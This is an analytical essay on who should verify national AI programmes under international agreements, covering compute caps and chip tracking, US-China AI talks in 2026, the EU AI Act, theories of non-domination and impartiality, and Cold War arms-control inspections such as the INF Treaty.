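# Who should verify national AI programmes: governments checking one another or a supranational inspectorate

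## What verifying a national AI programme means and where things stand

Verification, a term that artificial intelligence (AI) policy borrowed from arms control, is any process by which the parties to an agreement judge whether another party complies. A national AI programme is the AI development that a state runs, funds or permits on its territory, including the work of private laboratories for which it is answerable. If states agree to limit such programmes, they could inspect and monitor one another on reciprocal terms, which is called mutual verification or the sovereignty-based model, or they could leave the work to an institutional inspectorate, whose inspectors work for an international organisation rather than for any party. Defenders of the mutual model usually argue from non-domination, the idea that no state should be at another's mercy, while defenders of an inspectorate usually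 argue from impartiality, the idea that no one should judge their own case.

Suppose two rival states agree to cap the size of training runs. In training, a developer adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips. "Compute" refers both to these chips and to the work done on them. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so capping compute is a crude way to limit risk. Each state would then need a way to detect whether the other had exceeded the cap at an undeclared site.

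Without adequate verification, states may not reach a deal at all. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford and 19 other institutions, compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Both states would rather hold back together than race together, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they race. If each can detect a breach early enough to respond, a state gains much less from a secret breach, and holding back becomes an option again. The study's historical example is the end of the Cold War, when new methods of verifying missiles made more agreements realistic and helped make possible the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

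The Prover is the party trying to show that it complies, and the Verifier is the party examining the evidence. Under the training cap, each state has both roles.

A Verifier can do some of the work without the other side's cooperation by using national technical means, which are a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Harack and colleagues think that these methods can show the broad shape of a rival's AI activity, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but that no state has reliable knowledge of the computations another state carries out. A satellite photograph of a data centre shows a roof, cooling equipment and a power line, which can look much the same whether the chips inside are running a forbidden training run or answering customers' questions.

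So the Prover has to cooperate, which it can do in two ways. In direct verification, the Verifier checks the activity itself, for example by sending inspectors into a data centre to count chips. In indirect verification, an intermediary, typically a national regulator, counts the chips, and the Verifier reviews its records and methods. This keeps foreign inspectors out of the building, but the results are only as trustworthy as the regulator, which may not be very trustworthy if it answers to the Prover's government.

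A Prover that cooperates faces what researchers call the transparency-security tradeoff, because information that proves compliance may also expose secrets or weaknesses. To show that a training run stayed under the cap, the Prover might have to reveal its code, its data or the layout of a site that also serves its intelligence agencies. A rival could use this information to copy the Prover's methods or plan sabotage. Harack and colleagues treat this tradeoff as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they study. The training cap makes it worse because the Prover must show that no forbidden run took place. Disclosing some runs doesn't rule out others, so the Prover has to account for every place where a forbidden run could have happened, which means opening up far more than the activity that the agreement restricts.

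### What an inspector can check

Most proposals start from the chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, whereas chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worked out how the American and Chinese governments might check each other on the assumption that each would put a state's full resources into cheating. Between their study and that of Harack and colleagues, four things come up as candidates for checking:

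- The location of chips. Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, or the chips themselves send signals from which a Verifier can work out roughly where they are.
- The use of chips. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the Verifier re-runs a sample of the work or compares the register with physical measurements.
- The size of training runs. The Verifier adds up the chip time that remains unexplained and asks whether it would be enough for a run above the cap.
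- The abilities of finished models. The Verifier tests the model, having first confirmed that it is the same one that the Prover trained or uses.

Remote location uses the timing of a chip's replies to estimate where it is, without anyone entering the building. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. Because the signal has to go there and back, a chip whose reply arrives after 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers together narrow the area down. The weak point is the private key, a secret number inside the chip that it uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracts the key can make a different machine answer in the chip's place.

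Scher and Thiergart give several reasons for tracking chips rather than simply looking for data centres: developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, covert sites may be hard to find, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Verifiers would establish where the chips are at a starting date, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then track them continuously. Smuggling would defeat this procedure. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls concentrate chips in a few countries, which reduces the number of governments whose cooperation is essential.

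Knowing where the chips are does not settle what they have done, and here the arithmetic is unforgiving. Take round numbers, for illustration only. Let the cap be 10^26 operations, and let each chip manage 10^15 operations a second at its peak, of which a real training run uses 40 per cent. Then one chip delivers

0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour,

and a run at the cap takes 10^26 ÷ (1.4 × 10^18), or about 70 million chip-hours. A state with a million such chips has 8.76 billion chip-hours at its disposal every year. A secret run at the cap would need about 0.8 per cent of them. To rule out a single violation from the accounts alone, the Verifier would have to explain more than 99 per cent of everything those chips did in the year.

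Verifiers can't ignore small sites either. With the same numbers, a site with 5,000 chips would need about 19 months to reach the cap, but twenty such sites working together would reach it in about a month. Scher and Thiergart use the figure of 5,000 chips because a state that meant to cheat would spread out the large runs that, without restrictions, would happen in a few big data centres. The cap also has to fall as algorithms improve. If better algorithms produce the same capability from half the compute, negotiators have to halve the cap to get the same protection, and the share of chip time that may go unexplained falls to 0.4 per cent.

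Inspectors could try to avoid accounting for every hour of chip use by limiting the data traffic in and out of small groups of chips (Scher and Thiergart suggest 128 chips as an example). Chips that train a model together have to exchange large volumes of corrections to the model's weights, while chips that answer questions in text send out only a little data. A group with limited traffic could therefore still serve customers but could not usefully join a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access and monitoring, but they would not need to see any code.

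Testing finished models raises different problems. The Prover could hand over a weaker model than the one it really uses, and the Verifier could learn more than it should from access to the model. Secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved might solve both, though Scher and Thiergart doubted that the chips of 2024 could withstand attacks by a determined state. They also considered the science of evaluation too young for even a secure test to establish many of the properties a treaty might cover.

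Visits, counting and camera installation could start tomorrow. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes probably could too, and they have a long record in other fields and can provide evidence on almost any claim. Scher and Thiergart judged that the great majority of the other methods needed years of research first, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. This matters for the choice of inspector, because inspectors need to see more for themselves when the equipment can do less.

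Harack and colleagues reach a similar view under assumptions that make verification harder. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across scattered sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve fast, that armed forces and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even those uses. They find that rules about computation in data centres are not verifiable today, but would be after about five years of serious effort. They rate the prospects for verifying agreements on AI-enabled weapons as very limited now and still limited after those five years. They consider agreements to share knowledge about AI risks already verifiable, within political limits. These are judgments by experts who want verification to work, and nobody has yet tested the data-centre schemes between rival states. Their ranking of which agreements are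 easier to verify still looks more reliable than their five-year estimate.

### Kinds of inspector

Very different inspectors could verify the same cap on training runs, ranging roughly from a state that relies on its own resources to an authority that can give states orders.

| Kind of inspector | Who does the checking | What the inspected state has consented to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state acting alone | The Verifier's own intelligence services | Nothing | Satellite monitoring of data centres |
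| States inspecting each other | Officials of the other party | Visits and monitoring on reciprocal terms | The INF Treaty |
| An existing organisation with a new task | Staff of that organisation | A wider mandate for a body it already belongs to | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), if its members added AI to its work |
| A new treaty organisation | Staff of a body that the treaty creates | The inspection rules in the treaty | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in its own field |
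| A supranational authority | Staff of a body with binding powers | A general transfer of authority, once, at the start | The European Commission, towards companies that supply AI models |

The difference between "international" and "supranational" matters here, though people often use the words interchangeably. An arrangement is international if more than one state takes part, as when two governments exchange inspectors. A supranational body has the authority to bind a state without asking for its consent case by case.

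The IAEA is an institutional inspectorate, because its inspectors work for the agency rather than for any government, but it is also an intergovernmental body that acts through decisions of its member states. It checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use through declarations, inspections and monitoring, together known as safeguards. Each state concludes its own safeguards agreement, which sets what the inspectors may see. When member states negotiated wider inspection rights in the 1990s, each state could decide whether to accept them. If inspectors find a problem, a board of 35 governments decides how to interpret it.

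A supranational inspectorate would skip some of those steps. It could order a data centre to admit inspectors, or rule that a state had broken the agreement, and the state would already have accepted that such decisions were binding. States would still have to agree to create the authority, and could presumably leave it, but they would give their consent once, in general terms, before knowing what it would require of them. A call for "international inspectors" therefore doesn't specify who can overrule governments, which is what governments care about most. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" describe something much weaker than a supranational authority.

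### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty for verifying national AI programmes appears to be in force. There are only talks between the two leading AI powers, one supranational regulator with a large gap in its remit, and several voluntary arrangements.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former officials' argument that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They may well be right, but a Chinese official would worry about exactly that, so the tradeoff between transparency and security arises in the talks themselves, well before anyone inspects a data centre.

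On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. They did not discuss export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). At a briefing, China's commerce ministry described a session at that month's trade consultations as the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The formal announcement came at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. In the Chinese account, the two sides would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and open a communication channel for incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also gave November as the deadline, according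 to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

It is unclear whether the November round took place, because the only evidence here is a Taiwanese report written beforehand. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as the 27th and described several rounds of preparation on the agenda and the participants.

The dialogue's agenda is fairly clear. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the warning channel would let each side promptly alert the other to serious incidents. These remarks come from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A Hong Kong report, etnet's *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制* (2026), matches them and adds his warning against illusions about the countries' differences.

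The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Donald Trump went further and announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. No written statement from the talks includes the understanding on military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to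 keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out in late November.

Compared with the ranking by Harack and colleagues, these items form a slightly odd pattern. Sharing practice on testing is among the easier things to verify, and a warning channel scarcely needs verification, since each side decides what to report. The one substantive limit, human control of military AI, falls in the area where Harack and colleagues think verification is hardest. They expect the most progress on computation in data centres, which is absent from what the two governments have announced. Chips are a point of open conflict. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Any scheme to track chips across borders would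 have to start with this topic, which the negotiators left out in September.

The European Union already has a supranational body with the power to examine AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 92 of the Act it may evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts, demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses. The provider's home government has no veto. But the Act governs companies that put models on the European market, and checking them falls well short of verifying what a state does. Article 2 also leaves national security to the member states and exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission therefore cannot examine member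 states' most sensitive AI work, which is what a rival would most want to see.

National institutes have come closer to shared inspection, but only between friendly countries. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes (now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) published the results of joint tests they had run on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1 before the models' release. The companies gave access voluntarily. The tests showed that officials from two countries can examine the same model and publish a joint account of it, but neither government was trying to detect cheating by the other, and neither company was hiding a programme.

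The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, who agreed to maintain internal controls and accept outside auditors, the Associated Press reported that day. It gives foreign governments no right to inspect. The auditors could one day serve as intermediaries for indirect verification if China were willing to rely on people hired by American companies, which seems unlikely.

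The United States comes close to refusing any international control of AI. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. While it lasts, this policy rules out a supranational authority, but not necessarily reciprocal arrangements with one rival. Trump's phrase "joint guardrails, the two of us", reported by KJZZ, sounds like the beginning of such an arrangement.

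China's official texts are more supportive of international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the United Nations on creating an international institution to govern AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times. But the 2023 initiative also insists on respect for national sovereignty and has no provision for inspectors, so China's support for a world organisation does not mean it would let inspectors into its data centres.

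## Non-domination and impartiality as two standards for an inspector

The American and Chinese concerns about sovereignty are about who holds power over whom, so even a perfectly fair inspector would not settle them. A fair inspector could, however, reassure a government that expects its rival to twist the evidence. Philosophers discuss the first worry in the literature on non-domination and the second in the literature on impartiality. Both literatures began well before the debate on AI verification, so applying them to an inspector of data centres requires some inference.

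### Power that nobody has to use

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2016) defines domination as the power to interfere intentionally in someone's choice without that person's permission or control. This power comes in degrees, and at the extreme its holder can interfere without opposition or loss to itself. Interfering can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it, for example by bluffing. An inspectorate could do all three by ordering a data centre to close, reporting a breach that leads to sanctions, and hinting at evidence it doesn't have.

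Someone with such a power dominates others even if he never uses it. Pettit's example is a benevolent despot whose subjects live well and are well protected from one another. They owe all this to the despot's goodwill, and nothing would stop him from changing his mind. Conversely, a state that taxes its citizens interferes with them, but it doesn't dominate them if it acts on terms they have imposed on it.

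In *The Domination of States*, Gädeke (2016) describes interference as an event and domination as a lasting relation. Drawing on Pettit's earlier work, she distinguishes three harms of domination. It narrows people's choices. It makes them uncertain, so they try to please whoever holds the power. It also deprives them of their standing, because they can't speak freely and others don't take what they say at face value.

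A good record would therefore not show that an inspectorate meets the standard of non-domination. Suppose an agency can close any data centre in the world but closes none in twenty years. A government planning a new site still has to consider how the agency's director will react, and its diplomats may decide it is safer not to criticise the agency's budget.

### From persons to peoples

Pettit extends the idea to world politics, assuming that states will continue to exist. He defines a people as the individuals whom a state rules and in whose name it claims to act. A people is free internally if its members control their state. To be free externally, it must not be at the mercy of other states, multinational corporations or international agencies such as the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization. Pettit (2010), in *Legitimate International Institutions*,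 had already argued that an international agency can dominate the states it regulates much as a state can dominate its citizens.

He thinks the domination of a state is bad only because its citizens are dominated too. If an outside power can block certain laws, the citizens no longer fully control their state, however democratic it is at home.

A person's basic liberties include only choices that everyone can exercise at the same time, and Pettit limits the "sovereign liberties" of peoples in the same way. Sovereign liberties exclude interfering with other peoples (except perhaps in retaliation) and contributing one-sidedly to global harms, such as climate change or the rise of drug-resistant bacteria. If very large training runs endanger other countries, sovereign liberties probably exclude conducting them too. A state could then not complain of domination merely because a treaty caps its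 training runs, but it could still complain about the power of whoever enforces the cap.

His test for external freedom is whether the representatives of different countries can talk straight to one another, with nobody as master or supplicant. He admits that this is less vivid than his test for individuals, which is whether they can look others in the eye without fear or deference. It is also hard to measure, but it directs attention to how a government behaves when it disagrees with its inspector, which a count of inspections would not show.

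### Judges in their own case

The argument for impartiality is older. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke imagined people living without a common authority, each entitled to punish wrongs. He expected them to punish unfairly, because self-love makes people lenient towards themselves and their friends, and anger makes them too harsh on others. This state of nature lacks a "known and indifferent judge", meaning an impartial one. It also lacks a settled law and, often, the power to carry out a just sentence. Locke thought the rulers of independent states are in this condition with one another.

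Locke thought people were better off in the state of nature than under an absolute king, who judges his own case and answers to nobody. The most famous argument for an impartial judge therefore already includes a warning about judges whom nobody controls.

English law has long held that no one may be judge in his own case, and courts apply this rule without asking whether the judge was actually biased. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside rulings by Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. Nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. As with the benevolent despot, the objection was to his position and would have applied however well he behaved.

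The Permanent Court of International Justice applied the rule that no one may judge their own case to states in 1925. Britain and Turkey had left the decision on the border between Turkey and Iraq to the Council of the League of Nations, where both could vote on it. The court advised that the Council's decision had to be unanimous, but that neither Britain's nor Turkey's vote could block it. Under the same rule, a state accused of exceeding a training cap would have no vote on whether it had done so, and presumably neither would its accuser.

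In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), Brian Barry was more concerned with rules than with the people who apply them. He called rules impartial if people who wanted to agree on reasonable terms could all accept them, whatever their bargaining power. Impartiality in this sense did not require people to treat strangers like their own children in daily life. His main target was the theory that just terms are those from which every party gains. He objected that such terms reflect the parties' relative strength and give a party little reason to comply once it can cheat unnoticed. By Barry's standard, neutral officials may still be enforcing unfair rules. For example, one complaint about the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is that it helps enforce a treaty that lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while its inspectors check that the others have none.

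### From the two ideals to requirements

Non-domination requires that the inspected state keep some control over the power it faces. Gädeke notes that Pettit, in his work on how groups act, counts members' ability to exit or contest as a form of control, even if they never use it. In verification, contestation means a state can challenge an inspection or a finding before someone who can change it. Exit means it can leave the agreement without intolerable consequences. Reciprocity fits the straight-talk test, since two states with the same rights over each other have less reason to plead or command.

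Reciprocity and contestability can partly substitute for each other. A state can't inspect an international agency the way the agency inspects the state, so the agency would have to make up for the missing reciprocity by making its decisions easier to contest.

The right to leave is an awkward form of control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice. Suppose an AI treaty that capped runs at 10^26 operations had the same rule. A run at the cap takes about 70 million chip-hours, so a state with a million chips could finish one in about 70 hours. It could pass every inspection, give notice, wait three months, and exceed the cap within days of leaving. Negotiators would want to penalise leaving, perhaps by cutting off the supply of chips. But if the penalty is so heavy that no government could accept it, the right to leave no longer gives a state any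 control.

Consent at the start is not enough either. *“Globalising Sovereignty”?* (2015), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, tests Pettit's theory against the practice of international law, mostly in economic matters. It cites, among other cases, the arbitrations over the oil company Yukos, in which a tribunal ordered Russia in 2014 to pay more than 50 billion dollars for breaching the Energy Charter Treaty, which Russia had signed but never ratified. Whatever the merits of the awards, a state that accepts a tribunal in general terms may learn only much later what it has accepted, and a supranational inspectorate would ask for the same kind of consent.

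Impartiality has three other requirements. Inspectors must be independent, which means they take no instructions from any party and do not depend on one for their next job. The rules must be equal, so that the same evidence triggers the same inspection everywhere. Inspectors must also have no stake in what they find. Independence does not guarantee this, because an agency that takes orders from nobody could still benefit from finding violations if its budget grows with them.

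Even honest parties judge the same evidence differently if their stakes differ. Let *p* be the probability that a violation occurred, *F* the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of missing a real violation. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *pM*. Accusing is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a Verifier thinks that missing a violation is nine times as bad as making a false accusation. It should accuse as soon as the probability of a violation, *p*, exceeds 0.1. The Prover, which would suffer from the accusation, might consider a false one four times as bad as a missed violation, and would set the threshold at 0.8. If the evidence makes a violation 30 per cent likely, the two governments can honestly disagree about whether an accusation is justified.

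An outside inspector has no natural threshold to use instead. Someone must choose a value for *F* relative to *M*, and an inspector who chose it alone would be deciding how much risk other countries bear. Barry's point about rules matters more here than the inspector's character. The parties would have to agree on the standard of proof before they knew which of them it would hurt.

### Four inspectors

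The two standards are useful as separate tests because an inspector can meet either one without the other. Four imaginary inspectors cover all the combinations.

| Inspector | Non-domination | Impartiality |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral agency that can close data centres without review | Fails | Passes |
| Two rivals with equal rights to inspect each other | Mostly passes | Fails |
| A strong state that inspects a weak one without reciprocity | Fails | Fails |
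| An independent agency whose decisions are open to appeal | Passes if the appeal is effective | Passes |

The neutral agency has the same kind of power as the benevolent despot. Its staff may be incorruptible and its rules the same for everyone, but a state that receives a closure order can do nothing about it. If the agency held a licence key that the chips needed to run, it could close a site without sending anyone. Its defenders could reply that it acts only under a treaty that all parties accepted. That helps if the treaty specifies precisely when the agency may close a site. If the treaty refers only to "unacceptable risk", the agency decides what that means, and the parties lose the control they had when they signed.

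If one of the two rivals abuses its inspections to harass the other's engineers, it can expect the same treatment at home. In Pettit's terms, this threat of retaliation reduces domination without abolishing it. Equal inspection rights may also benefit one state more than the other. A state with fifty large data centres exposes more than a state with five, and a state with better intelligence services learns more from each visit. The arrangement fails the impartiality standard outright, because each government judges its own case and gains from a particular verdict.

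Germany was in the position of the weak state after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles limited its forces, and commissions of Allied officers inspected the country for compliance, while German officers had no right to inspect anything in France. Today, a country that needs chips might accept foreign inspectors in return. Pettit distinguishes constraints that a state adopts by treaty from constraints that others impose on it. But Gädeke considers a state dominated when it urgently needs a loan and lenders can demand reforms, and a state that urgently needs chips seems to be in the same position.

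An appeal can bring an independent agency into line with both standards, depending on who hears it. Member governments have a stake in the outcome, so an appeal to them would not be impartial. Judges could hear it instead, but their power would also need a check. Pettit allows authorities some discretion as long as they exercise it within limits that the people they govern have set and can enforce. This suggests that no further appeal is needed if the judges apply an agreed standard of proof, publish their reasons and hold office for limited terms.

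Speed is a harder problem. If an appeal suspends a closure order for a month, a million chips could complete a forbidden run about ten times before the hearing. If the order stays in force during the appeal, the agency can halt a country's AI work for a month on a mistaken suspicion. One compromise would let the agency stop only the suspected work, under an order that lapsed after a few days unless a court confirmed it. This would greatly reduce the agency's power to act before anyone could check it, but wouldn't eliminate it.

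### The dispute over the UN Secretariat

Both standards were at issue in a dispute over the leadership of the United Nations that came to a head in 1961. In September 1960, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the General Assembly that the Secretary-General should be replaced by a committee of three, with one member each from the Western, socialist and neutral countries, a plan that became known as the troika. Khrushchev was attacking Dag Hammarskjöld, the Swedish Secretary-General, whom Moscow accused of helping the West against the Congo's elected prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, during the UN operation there. When news of Lumumba's murder came out in February 1961, the Soviet government stopped recognising Hammarskjöld as Secretary-General.

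The quarrel soon spread to verification. American, British and Soviet diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, with an international inspectorate under a single administrator. In March 1961 the Soviet side demanded that a council of three run it instead. That spring Khrushchev explained to the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men.

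Hammarskjöld answered in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, the staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. He granted that officials have sympathies of their own, but thought they could recognise these and keep them out of their work. He feared that if officials represented blocs, the Secretariat would turn back into a conference of governments.

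Khrushchev's remark that there are no neutral men was an argument against impartiality, but it is too broad, since it would also disqualify every judge and football referee. His complaint about power was stronger, because the Security Council had given Hammarskjöld vague instructions on the Congo and then become deadlocked, leaving him alone to decide what they meant. Hammarskjöld saw this problem himself and responded by relying on the Charter and consulting the member states most involved, but the decision was still his.

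The troika would have removed that discretion, but each bloc could have stopped any action, including, under the test ban, an inspection of its own territory. The great powers would have been safe from the inspectorate, but each would have judged its own case. Smaller states would have gained less because they had more need of an organisation that could act. Hammarskjöld told the Assembly in October 1960 that they, not the big powers, needed the UN for their protection.

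The Korean armistice of 1953 had already set up something like a balanced panel of inspectors. One side chose Sweden and Switzerland and the other chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, none of which had fought in the war. The inspectors often split two against two, and the American-led command expelled the inspection teams from the South in 1956. An AI inspectorate with an American, a Chinese and a third director could run into similar trouble if each of them had a veto.

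After Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, the Assembly did not replace him with the committee Khrushchev wanted. In November it appointed U Thant of Burma as sole Acting Secretary-General. U Thant undertook to consult a small group of senior advisers, including an American and a Soviet official. This gave Moscow a way to make its views heard, but none of the advisers could veto his decisions.

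### Neither standard selects a model

Non-domination can also be a reason for an inspectorate, although the inspectorate's defenders tend to appeal to impartiality and defenders of the mutual model to non-domination. Pettit argues that peoples can be free of one another's power only within an international order that defines and protects their liberties, just as citizens need law. He wants states to act together, through international organisations, when they help a people in distress, because a single benefactor could make the people dependent on its goodwill. The same reasoning favours an agency over a single powerful inspector, at least for countries that could never inspect the United States or China on equal terms.

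He adds the condition that the organisations must keep to standards all their members can recognise, or they may come to dominate those members themselves. He also expects strong states to have undue influence on some international bodies, so he advises weaker states to combine rather than rely on those bodies alone. A group of middle powers with a joint team of inspectors would fit this advice rather well, though it would not be purely a case of governments checking one another or of a supranational inspectorate.

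Some republicans go much further. José Luis Martí has argued for a global republic as a remedy for global domination. Pettit concedes that a world state might serve the ideal better than the present order, but sets this aside because he can't see states giving up their existence together. His support for a world of many states therefore rests partly on what he thinks is feasible, and a reader who disagrees about that could accept his theory of freedom and still want a supranational inspectorate.

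Impartiality doesn't require a supranational authority. Locke thought the state of nature lacked a settled law, an impartial judge and the power to enforce verdicts, but the first two can exist without the third. A treaty can supply the law, and independent inspectors can act as the judge, publishing their findings and leaving the response to governments. Findings without enforcement might not deter a determined cheat, but they would be no less impartial. Two rivals could even keep inspecting each other and send only disputed cases to a neutral panel.

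### States or their citizens

The discussion so far has treated the state as the party that needs protection, but for Pettit the state matters only because of its people. Gädeke objects that his theory grants a claim against outside domination only to states that represent their people, which leaves oppressive and failing states with no such claim of their own. She quotes him as saying that it "would be madness" to treat the external freedom of such a state as an ideal, since this might license mass murder.

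This matters in practice for AI verification because China, one of the two leading AI powers, holds no competitive national elections. Gädeke points out that, for Pettit, a state without democratic procedures may still count as representative if it is effective and doesn't oppress its citizens. Somebody would have to decide whether China qualifies, and its main rival would have a strong stake in the answer.

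Her own argument is that even under a dictatorship, people keep the power to bring the state under their control one day. She imagines a small country in which rebels overthrow a dictator, but a much stronger neighbour still dominates it. The rebels can build the state they want only as long as the neighbour doesn't mind. So by dominating the dictator's state, the neighbour had been dominating its people too. Her argument implies that if outsiders had uncontrolled power to shut down an authoritarian government's AI data centres, they would still have that power when a democratic government took over.

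Pettit's defenders might answer that outside domination of a cruel regime can free more people than it harms. Gädeke replies that a powerful state which decides this for itself is already dominating, whatever it decides. She allows outsiders to interfere only if common institutions authorise them. This seems the better position for a verification treaty, because inspectors could enter a data centre in any country under the same rules, without anyone having to grade the governments first. Gädeke's position also brings non-domination close to Barry's demand for rules that everyone can accept.

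Citizens can't control an AI programme they know nothing about, and two governments that inspect each other may be happy to keep each other's secrets. Each could learn that the other was building a system to watch its own population, find no breach of the training cap, and stay silent. A supranational inspectorate could do the same if it reported only to governments. Publishing the main findings would help citizens under either model, though security concerns limit how much detail a government would allow.

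Critics also argue that Pettit looks for domination only where an identifiable agent holds power, while the global economy can keep whole peoples dependent without anyone having planned it. They add that he exaggerates how separate peoples are and how much a state can achieve alone. Pettit does say that only agents can dominate, but he also recognises that some structures make it easier for them to do so, and he says that relieving domination will often mean changing these structures first.

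His reply works fairly well for AI chips, because the dependence is created by agents, namely the chipmakers and the US Commerce Department. It works less well for a country that has no large data centres and could not afford to build any. Equal inspection rights are worth little to such a country, since it has no experts to send and nothing that others want to see. Even if nobody dominates it through the inspections, it must live with a cap that the owners of the chips designed. Barry's standard deals with this case more directly. The country could reasonably reject a cap that applied only to newcomers and let today's leaders keep what they had already trained, whoever the inspectors were.

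## The case for governments verifying one another

Defenders of mutual verification can admit that rivals inspecting each other are not impartial. They can answer that a government holding its own training runs below a cap cares about whether it is safe rather than about getting an impartial verdict, and that it believes its own people first on that question. If the head of an international agency told an American president that China was complying, the president would still ask the CIA, and would probably believe the CIA if the two disagreed.

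When two governments inspect each other, the threat of retaliation restrains each of them as host and as inspector. Neither has to create an authority above itself that could come to dominate them both. A state that catches its rival cheating can also leave the agreement and resume its own programme without first persuading a board of other governments that its evidence is good enough.

For most of the years between 1972 and 2026, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited their nuclear weapons under agreements in which each side verified the other's compliance.

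### From satellites to factory gates

Under the SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) agreements of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile silos and submarines with national technical means, chiefly satellites. The agreements gave neither side the right to on-site inspections. To keep the counting possible, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede them by deliberate concealment. Either side could raise doubts about the other's compliance in a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials of both countries met in private.

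Satellites can't see inside a factory or a sealed canister. The United States had proposed on-site inspections for more than 30 years before it obtained them on any scale, according to the official American history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993). It obtained them through the INF Treaty of December 1987, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union declared 1,846 of these missiles and the United States declared 846.

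Verification began with each side handing over a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, which it had to update every six months. National teams then checked the lists. In July and August 1988, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet teams carried out 31. Together they recorded 7,681 items. One team from each side also picked missiles at random and measured them, so that later inspectors would know the exact dimensions to look for.

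After this, the treaty (1987, Reagan Library copy) allowed each side 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors named the site only after they had landed in the country. Escorts stayed with them throughout, and the two team leaders signed the same report. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, acknowledged that it was not an "anytime/anywhere" regime and said a visit gave his government more confidence about that particular site.

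The closest monitoring took place at a missile plant in Votkinsk, near the Urals. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside it and watched its gates around the clock, but they had no right to go in. The plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The missiles' first stages looked alike, but the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25, so the Americans could X-ray any rail car big enough to hide a banned missile. Eight times a year they could also pick a canister and look inside. The inspectors could establish that no SS-20s were leaving the plant, but they did not learn how the Soviet Union built the SS-25.

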